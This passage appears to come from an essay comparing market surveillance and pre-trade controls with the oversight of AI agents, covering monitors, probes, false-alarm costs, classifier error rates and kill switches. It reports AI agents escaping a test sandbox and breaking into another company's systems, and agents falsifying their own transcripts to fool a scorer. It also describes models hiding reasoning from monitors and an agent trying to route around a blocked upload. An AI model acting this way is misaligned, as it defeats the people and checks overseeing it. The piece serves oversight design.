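Most agents write out their reasoning as they work, in a record called a chain of thought. A second AI model can read it and raise an alert before the agent acts. If Coscia's trading program had produced a similar record, prosecutors might not have needed its programmer's testimony to show intent.

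In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the breach, which estimates that the chain-of-thought monitor OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor wasn't running at the time. OpenAI made this estimate after the fact, but if it is even roughly right, people would have had plenty of time to step in, and the failure was a gap in coverage, like the venues missing from JPMorgan's surveillance.

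METR, a research organisation that investigated the breach, also found that the agents had looked into how to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

An operator can prevent agents from editing transcripts by storing them where the agents have no access. Reasoning that is incomplete or misleading from the start is a harder problem, and it may be getting worse. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text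 will miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Trading records contain nothing comparable to a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers what the model is about to do.

Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In his December 2026 post, Lindsey argues that such methods are becoming more urgent as written reasoning becomes less informative. But his team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

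The British bank Barclays has tried the idea on tool calls. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) recorded the activations of two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, just before each step of a multi-step task. One probe predicted whether the step required a tool, and another predicted whether the next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. High-risk actions included logging in, sending messages out and executing dangerous commands. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, calls the system a research setup.

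The risk probe classified 90.3% of tool calls correctly on GPT-OSS and 88.5% on Gemma. These figures overstate how well it detects risk, because most calls in the data were low-risk. A monitor that labelled every call low-risk would have scored 88.8% and 86.7% without catching any high-risk calls. The probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls with GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 with Gemma, so it missed about three in ten.

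Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk labels using groups of keywords, a scheme they acknowledge is rough. If keywords can sort the calls, the harness could use them to check each call before carrying it out, without looking inside the model. A login also isn't misconduct in itself. To be useful, a probe has to detect something the tool call doesn't show, such as whether the agent is logging in to do its job or to steal data, and this experiment didn't test for that.

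The other probe is more promising here because it can flag a missing tool call, which leaves no entry in the log. In a replay of 760 episodes, GPT-OSS failed to use a tool on about a third of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged roughly 75% of those omissions. For example, it could flag that an agent is about to answer a question about a customer's balance without looking it up.

Barclays also ran into FINRA's problem of explaining what a learned detector has learned. Tatsat and Shater first broke the activations down into features they could describe, so that an auditor could see what had set off a warning. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on data like the training data, but harder to inspect. Some of the descriptions make sense, since several of the features that mattered most for risk in Gemma concerned passwords and logins. Others wouldn't help an auditor much,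 such as "motivation / overcoming challenges", the label of one of the top five features in GPT-OSS.

It's unclear how well any of these monitors would work on unfamiliar agents. The Barclays risk probe did worse on a second set of tasks with different tools. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) tested similar monitors in a simulated household and a simulated shop. Activations alone didn't consistently predict an agent's next bad action, though adding information about the context helped in several cases. Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* objects that reports of successful monitoring usually lack either a test on agents and domains the monitor wasn't trained on or evidence that the signal drives the bad behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it. The test matters more for an alarm, which can be useful even if its signal doesn't cause the bad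 behaviour, as long as it works on unfamiliar agents and domains.

Access is a more practical obstacle. Barclays could read the activations because it ran open models itself. An operator who rents a closed model normally receives only text, so the provider would have to run the monitor. But the provider may not know things the operator could find out from its own accounts, such as that the supplier the agent is about to pay doesn't exist.

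## False alarms and the cost of reviewing them

When a monitor looks for something rare, nearly all of its alerts can be false even if it is accurate. Harmful actions are probably rare in most agent fleets, as manipulation is among securities orders. The number of reviewers an operator needs depends heavily on how rare those actions are.

### Precision when misconduct is rare

Suppose a fleet takes N actions a day and a share π of them is harmful. A detector flags a share s of the harmful actions (its detection rate) and a share f of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). That makes πsN true alerts and (1 − π)fN false ones. Precision, the share of alerts that point to real misconduct, is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. N cancels out:

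precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

In an invented example, a fleet takes a billion actions a day, one in a million of which is harmful. The detector flags 99% of harmful actions (s) and 0.1% of harmless ones (f). Each day it flags 990 of the 1,000 harmful actions and about a million harmless ones, so its precision is just under 0.1%.

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, one person can handle 48 in an eight-hour day, so the operator needs about 21,000 reviewers. Each of them would see a real case roughly once a month.

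Detecting every harmful action would add only ten true alerts a day and leave the workload about the same, while halving f would halve it. Precision also depends on how often the fleet's actions are harmful. If one action in a thousand were harmful, the same detector would have a precision of about 50%. A buyer therefore learns very little about the precision to expect on its own fleet from a vendor's test in which half the examples were harmful.

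π is the hardest of these numbers to find. Canada's industry self-regulator, CIRO, oversaw about 544 million trades in the year to March 2025, according to its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The following year, it referred 32 manipulation cases to the provincial regulators, according to the law firm BLG (2026). Misconduct serious enough to refer is rare, but one case can involve thousands of orders, and nobody can count the manipulation that went unnoticed.

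### Adding a second check

The operator can add a slower, more careful model that checks only the actions the detector has flagged. If it keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 940 true alerts and 10,000 false ones remain. Reviewing them would take about 230 reviewers, each of whom would see about four real cases a day, but the operator would miss another 50 harmful actions.

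The slower model adds little computation because it runs on only one action in a thousand. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this arrangement to cut overhead from 23% to about 1% for its constitutional classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations.

The 1% error rate is the weak point of this estimate. It may well hold for ordinary harmless actions, but the slower model reviews only the million actions that the detector scored as most harmful, and it could misjudge a larger share of those. If both models tend to misclassify the routine deletion of test files as sabotage, the slower one might keep half of the false alerts, and the operator would need about 10,400 reviewers.

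A shared blind spot also hides real misconduct. The slower model never reviews the ten harmful actions that the detector missed. If the operator ran both models on every action, an independent second model would probably catch nearly all of the ten, but a model with the same blind spot would catch none.

The detector may also catch less than 99% on a given day, because that figure is an average over many kinds of harm. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake at once, and if the detector can't recognize that mistake, it will miss nearly every instance. A second check is more independent if it uses information the detector lacks, such as the bank's record of who owns the account an agent is about to pay.

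### What regulators do with their alerts

Some of the best public data comes from Britain's FCA, which runs its own surveillance and also receives reports from firms. Between February 2020 and December 2021, its software raised 127,873 alerts for insider dealing and manipulation, or about 250 per working day, according to JWG's *FCA seeks tech boost for market surveillance*, a repost of a Thomson Reuters article. The article put the daily input at roughly 30 million transaction reports and 200 million order messages, while the FCA (2022) put order reports at over 100 million. By either count, the software raised at most about two alerts per million reports. The detector in the invented example raises about a thousand per million, though the comparison is rough because one alert can cover many orders. The FCA's alerts are few enough for people to review, but nobody knows how much misconduct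 the software misses.

Over nearly the same period the FCA opened 52 investigations, about one for every 2,500 alerts. The FCA's *Information on insider dealing* (2023) cautions against inferring precision from ratios like this one. One case may start from a single alert or correspond to dozens, and the number of alerts changes when staff experiment with the settings. The regulator also said it was "comfortable with various levels of false positives".

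British and EU firms must run their own surveillance and send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) when they reasonably suspect market abuse. The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025, of which 679 concerned manipulation and nearly all the rest insider dealing. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, surveyed all 30 national regulators in the European Economic Area and counted 5,981 STORs for 2024, 8% fewer than in 2023 (*Report on Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)*, 2025).

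The FCA (2020) released a breakdown of what had happened by mid-July 2020 to the STORs it had received since the start of March:

| Status | STORs |
|---|---|
| Received | 1,262 |
| Closed after a first look | 486 |
| Passed to a foreign regulator | 388 |
| First look unfinished | 283 |
| Sent to preliminary review | 105 |
| Review finished, no further action | 9 |
| Review finished, investigation opened | 4 |
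| Review unfinished | 92 |

About one in nine of the reports that passed the first look went to a preliminary review. Most of those reviews were unfinished, so four is the minimum number of investigations. In the whole of 2018, the FCA investigated 61 of 5,107 insider dealing reports, or 1.2%, according to MoneyAge's *FCA only investigates handful of tip-offs*. The FCA called the comparison misleading because the total included duplicates and foreign cases as well as false positives.

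Many investigations also come to nothing. The FCA opened 21 insider trading investigations from 2021 to 2024. When it published the figures, 12 had closed without further action and the other nine were still open. The FCA said in 2022 that strong suspicion often comes with weak or non-existent evidence, so a closed case may be a false alarm or a real offence that nobody could prove. This makes precision hard to measure even after cases close.

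Still, more than 70% of the FCA's market abuse investigations begin with a STOR, according to ACA's *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions*. A source of tips that is usually wrong can be a regulator's best one if sorting the tips takes little staff time. The FCA took an average of 80 days to close a STOR after receiving it in 2024, according to its *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025), but it doesn't record the hours its staff spend on each, so it's unclear how much staff time the sorting takes.

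### Banks and brokers that stopped looking

There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of their own alerts that firms report. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, writes that the false positive rate is almost 100% at some firms. That must refer to the share of alerts that are false, which is 99.9% in the invented example even though f is 0.1%. The figure is plausible but reads like a rule of thumb. Actual counts come mostly from enforcement cases, and so from firms that did surveillance badly.

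Velocity Clearing, an American broker that FINRA fined $1 million in 2025, is an extreme case. Its software raised nearly 150,000 alerts for possible spoofing, wash trading and similar conduct between December 2019 and June 2023. The firm closed 98% of them without investigation, about a third on the day they appeared, according to Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine*. For part of that time, one employee, who also had other duties, reviewed them all.

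Velocity then bought a new system, which raised about 15.2 million alerts, according to LeapRate's *FINRA Fines Velocity Clearing $1m Over Supervisory Failures*. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would have kept more than 1,200 people busy for a year. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* reports that the firm left more than 5 million of them unaddressed.

Overload doesn't explain every failure. In April 2026 FINRA fined JPMorgan Securities $3.25 million over its supervision of sales to customers, which is separate from the gaps in its trading surveillance. Leung (2026) writes that the firm's systems raised nearly 10,000 alerts and that staff closed most of them without substantively reviewing the account. The violations ran for more than four years, so if the alerts were spread evenly, one of the largest banks in the world had fewer than ten to review per working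 day.

### How firms cut false alarms

The usual remedy is to set separate thresholds for each type of instrument. A rule for insider dealing may look for a large price move soon after a trade, but a 3% move is ordinary for a small company's stock and very unusual for a government bond. With one threshold for everything, analysts get too many alerts about small stocks or none about bonds. The FCA's *Market Watch 69* (2022) describes this problem at some firms. Thresholds for agents likewise need to vary by job, because a $5,000 payment is routine for an agent that buys office equipment but very odd for one that schedules meetings.

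Firms can also easily use thresholds to hide a shortage of staff. According to Global Trading's *A Closer Look at “Effective” Surveillance*, some firms set them to reduce the number of alerts, and so miss more misconduct. The FCA found a few firms that looked for insider dealing only in the 24 hours before news came out, though insiders may know about a takeover for weeks. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* describes a case in which a broker's software ignored possible spoofing orders if the trader had entered them more than a minute before the trade they were meant to help.

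Firms can also group alerts. If one trader sets off forty in a morning, an analyst can review them as a single case and read the news and the account history only once. If the invented fleet's alerts came in groups of forty, some 520 reviewers could handle them without a second model. But the analyst may judge the group by its first few alerts and close the whole case, missing one that was different. Grouping by account may also split up a scheme run through several accounts.

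Risk ranking puts the most worrying alerts at the top of the queue. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes setting the level of monitoring by an action's stakes, how easily someone can reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has, for example to choose its own tools. A bank transfer would come ahead of a meeting summary. But ranking doesn't remove any alerts, so if there are more than the staff can read, it only determines which ones they skip. Alerts about an agent that leaks customer records one at a time could stay near the bottom indefinitely. Reviewing a random sample of low-ranked alerts would give the operator some chance of noticing the leak.

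Firms can easily see whether tuning has reduced the number of alerts, but they have much more trouble seeing which useful alerts it has removed. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) describes a firm whose model for corporate bonds was supposed to flag trades made shortly before a large price move. Because of a coding error, it did so only if the firm also traded the bond on the day the price moved. The model still produced a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to STORs, so for years the firm believed it was working. Compliance staff discovered the error only after the trading desk reported something suspicious and they found no matching alert.

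The FCA also reviewed how nine investment banks tested one of their surveillance models, and found that about half focused mainly on thresholds. Adjusting thresholds probably wouldn't have revealed the coding error. An operator of agents can run a more direct test by planting harmless actions that look harmful in the log and counting how many reach a reviewer.

### Error rates of agent monitors

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for auto mode, a feature of its programming agent Claude Code. A classifier checks the agent's tool calls and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user wanted. It has two stages, a fast filter and a slower check, and both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Claude Almanac's *Auto mode*.

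According to gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's March results, the filter alone had a false positive rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real tool calls, and the two stages together had a rate of 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. The slower second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms but also about one in nine of the correct ones. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

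Researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich got far worse results on their own test, which used tasks such as deleting old code branches and restarting services, and varied how specific the instructions were. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (19.0%) and 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (19.8%), so a block was almost no evidence that an action was harmful. Another Claude model did most of the labelling, with some human checks. The test is much harder than ordinary traffic, but users most need the classifier when their instructions are unclear.

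In August 2026, Anthropic reported further tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't give a new false positive rate, so it's unclear whether the stronger classifier also blocks more legitimate work.

The post reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing down legitimate work. But at a false positive rate of 0.4% per call, about 10% of sessions with 25 calls would include a block even if every call were harmless.

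If every alert went to a person, a false positive rate of 0.4% would be unworkable, because the fleet with a billion daily actions would need more than 80,000 reviewers. Auto mode can work at that rate because most blocks go back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. Claude Code returns to asking for approval by hand only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Being able to send a block back to the agent is probably the most useful difference between agents and markets for reducing the work false alarms create, but an agent that is good at finding another way may find one that the classifier misses. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. The classifier stopped that attempt.

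### Reviewers who approve by habit

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks its user for approval before running many commands, and users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The high approval rate alone therefore doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

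The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an engineer whose database was at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier beats manual approval. But indifference alone can't easily explain the decline over a session, which one would expect of people who have just approved fifty harmless requests. If reviewers pay less attention when fewer alerts are real, low precision wastes their time and also makes them less likely to catch the real cases. The 21,000 reviewers who each see one real case a month would probably miss many of them.

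The results also show that a tired reviewer adds little to a classifier. The testers refused six, or about 5%, of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so some commands were apparently hard for both to catch.

Users are much more critical when Claude shows them a plan for a whole task, and reject 39% of plans. Many of those rejections surely have nothing to do with safety, but a plan comes up far less often than a command and includes the purpose of the work, which makes problems easier to notice. An operator with few reviewers should probably have them read plans and whole cases, and leave most individual tool calls to software.

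## Limits checked before an action is sent

Brokers have used software to approve individual orders for years. Most of these pre-trade controls are far simpler than an AI classifier, because they only compare the numbers in an order with preset limits.

### The end of naked access

By 2010 many brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, bypassing the broker's own systems. Traders called this naked access when nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily US stock trading.

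The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them. The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Mistaken orders from a single firm had already caused a similar problem in September 2008, when they briefly drove Google's share price down by 93%.

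The SEC's answer was Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. It covers every broker with direct access to an exchange, including a broker that trades only for itself. The broker's systems must automatically reject an order that

- would take the client over its credit limit, or the broker over its own capital limit;
- looks like a mistake because of its price or size, or because it repeats an earlier order;
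- breaks a rule that applies before trading, such as a ban on the client trading a particular stock.

The broker must also keep unauthorised people off its trading systems and make sure its surveillance staff get an immediate report of every trade.

All of these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker may buy the software, but not from the client or the client's affiliates, and only the broker's own staff may change the limits. The SEC reasoned that a client in charge of its own limits would in effect be policing itself. The one exception is for a client that is also a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The two brokers can then agree in writing that the client will handle some of the regulatory checks, but the first broker stays responsible and can't hand over the credit and size limits. Its chief executive must certify every year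 that the controls comply with the rule.

The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, which had a capital limit but hadn't linked it to the system that sent its orders, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

The EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, usually called RTS 6, are more specific. *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* requires a price collar, a maximum order value, a maximum number of shares and a limit on messages. The American rule doesn't mention a message limit, though a flood of tiny orders and cancellations could pass every test of price, size and credit and still slow an exchange down. European exchanges must also run their own price and size checks, under a companion regulation that Britain has kept (FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*). On the New York Stock Exchange, such limits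 are optional for the broker. Requiring checks at both the firm and the exchange is safer than requiring them only at the firm, because the exchange's limit still applies if the firm forgets its own or sets it badly.

### One order, five checks

Suppose a stock last traded at $20.00, and a client's program sends an order to buy 3,000 shares at $20.05. The broker's system might run these checks (the limits are invented):

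| Check | Limit for this client | This order |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Within 5% of the last price, so $19.00 to $21.00 | $20.05 |
| Maximum size | 10,000 shares and $250,000 | 3,000 shares, $60,150 |
| Credit limit | $1 million | $900,000 already in use, $960,150 with this order |
| Duplicate check | Three identical orders a second | The first |
| Message rate | 200 messages a second | The 41st |

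The order passes. Suppose a bug then makes the program send it repeatedly. Every copy has an ordinary price and size, but the second copy would bring the total to $1,020,300, so the credit limit stops it. If the client had been using less of its credit, the duplicate check would have stopped the fourth.

Each check catches mistakes that the others miss. The SEC's release mentions a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so limits on value and credit don't catch the error, but the price collar rejects the order.

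The credit limit counts orders when the client enters them, not when they trade, because a fast program could send thousands more in the meantime. This overstates the risk from market makers, who cancel nearly all their orders. The SEC therefore lets brokers weight each order by the chance that it will trade, as long as they keep checking that their estimates are accurate.

The checks take very little time. When the New York Stock Exchange added to its own set in 2023, it expected them to take "significantly less than one microsecond" altogether, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2023). Even that delay matters to some traders. *Exstill* (2026) mentions a record of 13.9 nanoseconds for trading hardware to react to a price. The exchange therefore runs every order through the checks, whether or not the broker has set limits. Citadel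 Securities, a large market maker, had warned that if only the firms that opted in were slowed, everyone would have a reason to opt out.

### Choosing the numbers

The SEC expects a broker to base each client's limits on the client's business, finances and usual trading, record its reasons, and keep the limits up to date. The SEC didn't set the numbers itself, because a limit that suits a pension fund would be useless for a high-frequency trader.

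Limits that are too tight block legitimate orders. Some firms complained about the duplicate check in particular, since a client may have good reason to send several identical orders, for example to buy a large amount in equal pieces. Limits so loose that they never block anything are probably the more common problem, because traders complain only about limits that reject their orders.

Limits also tend to drift from their intended levels, for example when a broker raises one for a busy day and forgets to lower it. FINRA's *Market Access* lists this as something firms should guard against, along with relying on outside software they don't understand. Some firms had let a trading platform set their limits for bond orders and weren't sure what the limits were.

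### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

A hard block stops an order and can't be overridden by the trader, while a soft block only produces a warning that the trader can dismiss. On 2 May 2022 Citigroup's London brokerage lost $48 million, largely because it had a soft block where it needed a hard one. Britain's FCA and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, both investigated. Each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the morning almost minute by minute.

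A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. One of the tools for building such baskets of shares was down, so the trader entered the basket directly in the order system, but typed 58 million into the box for index units instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

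The trader checked the basket's value in a field that relied on a price feed. That feed was also down, and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks and the rest were soft. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but without the price feed it couldn't show the basket's value. Its message, at the bottom of the list, read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the value of the whole basket). The trader could cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and chose to override them. A last box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

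| What happened to the orders | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system began to sell, then suspended | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing stopped | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Human monitoring didn't help much. The staff who normally monitored such orders were on leave. The desk covering for them received 284 alerts about very large orders but didn't pass them on, even while its staff were phoning around the firm and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software hid nearly all of the alerts, and that team didn't send its first email until 9:31. The trader had already cancelled the orders at 9:10, after noticing a strange position in another system and trying several times.

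In those 14 minutes Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European stocks fell to just over 4% below its previous close. The loss could have been far larger, but the trading system was designed to spread its sales over the whole day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted. Having AI agents carry out large tasks gradually also gives people time to notice when a task is wrong.

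The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. London added one eleven days after the error, set at $4 billion, the limit New York was then using. That would have stopped a $444 billion basket, but it is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a mistake that multiplied the order by fifty could still get through with only a soft warning.

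Another limit in the trading system suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years.

The missing price feed is probably the most useful detail for anyone designing checks for AI agents. It disabled two safeguards, and both let the order through. A check that can't get the data it needs should block the action. Operators also shouldn't put much trust in warnings, since people who see hundreds of them start approving by habit.

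### Agent actions that have a size

Many actions by AI agents can be measured as easily as an order. An operator can cap the size of a payment, an agent's daily spending, its tool calls per minute, and the number of records it deletes or people it emails. A duplicate check would stop an agent from refunding the same customer four hundred times. A permission list names the tools, websites and suppliers an agent may use. It serves the same purpose as a broker's list of restricted stocks, but is stricter because it blocks everything it doesn't name.

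Like the credit limit, a spending cap for agents should count commitments as well as payments, since an agent that has booked ten non-refundable hotel rooms owes the money even if the hotel hasn't charged for them yet.

A broker that gives a client $1 million of credit across five exchanges can set a limit of $200,000 on each, but then the client can't use credit left over on one exchange to trade on another. An operator with a budget of $50,000 for a fleet of a thousand agents faces the same problem. It can give each agent $50, which may be too little for any of them to do its job, or have them all draw on the same budget, tracked by one shared counter. The shared counter takes longer to check, but agents are slow enough to tolerate the delay. In a trading simulation that *Exstill* describes, a fairly small language model took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision.

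The hardest part of the Market Access Rule to copy may be its requirement of "direct and exclusive control". If an agent's spending limit exists only in its instructions, or in a settings file it can edit, the agent is like a client with naked access, and the company named on the account is like the broker.

### Harm without a size, and harm in small steps

Code changes are as hard to check with numerical limits as emails are. Ten thousand changed lines may only rename a variable, while a single changed line can switch off a website's password check. A numerical limit on such actions only restricts how often an agent can do harm.

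An agent can also do harm through a series of actions that each pass the check. For example, an agent with a $1,000 cap on each payment could make ten payments of $900. The American and European rules deal with this by requiring some limits over a period of time as well as on each order, and an operator can do the same with a daily total. The total has to cover all the operator's agents, because otherwise ten agents could make one $900 payment each.

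Limits are harder to set when the steps are of different kinds. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a folder, makes the folder public so that a colleague can open it, and later emails somebody the link. Its permission list may allow all three kinds of action. An operator could add a rule about the combination, barring an agent that has read customer records from sending anything outside the company. But a customer service agent has to read a customer's record and then write to that customer. The rule would need an exception for the address in the record, and every other job would need exceptions of its own.

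Markets haven't solved this either. The spoofer's false bid for 9,000 shares at $20.01, in the earlier example, would pass the size limit in the table above, and the rest of his orders would look even more ordinary. The SEC didn't expect pre-trade checks to catch him, and its Market Access Rule leaves the search for manipulation until after the trade, when the whole pattern is visible. Operators of agents will need both checks before an action and review afterward for the same reason.

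### What agent platforms offer in 2026

Most of the gates described here are available, though usually not in one product. Claude Code lets a company allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval, and employees can't override the rules that the company sets centrally. Anthropic warns in its documentation that rules about a command's details are fragile, because the same command can often be written in several ways. Limits on share orders don't have this problem, because an order for 3,000 shares can be written in only one way. Claude Code can also stop a run when the model has cost a certain amount, but this limits only the cost of running the agent, not the value of what it buys or deletes.

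Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, can check every tool call against written rules at a gateway outside the agent's code. The payments company Stripe issues virtual cards with limits on each purchase, total spending and the type of shop, so an operator can give each agent its own card. Such a card is probably the closest equivalent to a broker's credit limit, because a separate company enforces it.

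*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) goes further. It proposes placing small modules next to every AI model in a financial firm to enforce rules within milliseconds. Other modules would apply the firm's policies, and people would have to approve decisions in high-risk settings. The system is only a proposal. Some of its modules could themselves be AI agents, which would make the kinds of mistakes that a fixed limit avoids.

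Developers don't always build these gates in, even though they are available. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents based on language models. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven of the designs came with code, and none of the seven enforces a position limit or a stop-loss outside the model. (A position limit caps how much of something a trader may hold, and a stop-loss sells automatically once losses reach a set amount.) In four of the seven, the code lacked a component that the paper or documentation described, in one case an agent meant to manage risk.

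Orders from any trading algorithm must pass limits on size and price before they reach an American or European exchange, and these limits work independently of the algorithm. The academic designs lack such limits, which is understandable because none of the released code can send an order. But Wang and Saxena point out that developers copy these designs, the most popular of which has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

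Customers are also starting to let agents trade with real money. By September 2026 the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for agentic trading. An order from one of these accounts has to pass the checks of a broker covered by the Market Access Rule before it can reach an exchange. Those checks protect the broker and the market from very large mistakes, but they do much less for a customer with $20,000, whose agent could lose most of it through small, correctly priced orders that never come near a limit.

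## Kill switches

A kill switch lets someone stop a faulty program that has got past its limits. It immediately blocks one participant's new orders and usually cancels those still waiting. Exchanges took a strong interest in kill switches after 1 August 2012, when a faulty program lost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Staff could see that the program was malfunctioning but didn't disconnect it for 45 minutes.

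### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed US stocks. One of its systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an old router function called Power Peg.

Knight stopped using its Power Peg function in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter was supposed to stop the function once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop.

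In July 2012 Knight began replacing Power Peg with new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a colleague to check the work.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

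Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which, without its counter, kept trading after it had filled each customer's order. It made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other stocks, and would have to buy them back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

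When the market opened, senior staff noticed the positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account, and unwanted positions were arriving at an average of about $2.5 million a second. The monitor that displayed them wasn't connected to order entry, so exceeding the limit didn't stop any orders. It also raised no alerts and didn't show the limit, which staff had to remember.

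The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and orders sent to those servers then activated Power Peg there too. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad update, and an operator whose agents misbehave after a model change may be tempted to do the same. It is safer to disconnect the system before looking for the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance for its staff on when to disconnect a system.

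Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies if they lost too much, but nothing similar for the router. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million for breaking the Market Access Rule.

Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and all of the exchanges that Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago staff interviewed had experienced at least one runaway program, according to Finextra's *Chicago Fed calls for tighter control of high speed traders*. In one case, someone fixing the bug that caused one runaway program introduced a bug that caused another.

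### Switches at the firm, the broker and the exchange

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) called for risk controls at every step of the trading process. Kill switches now exist at three of those steps.

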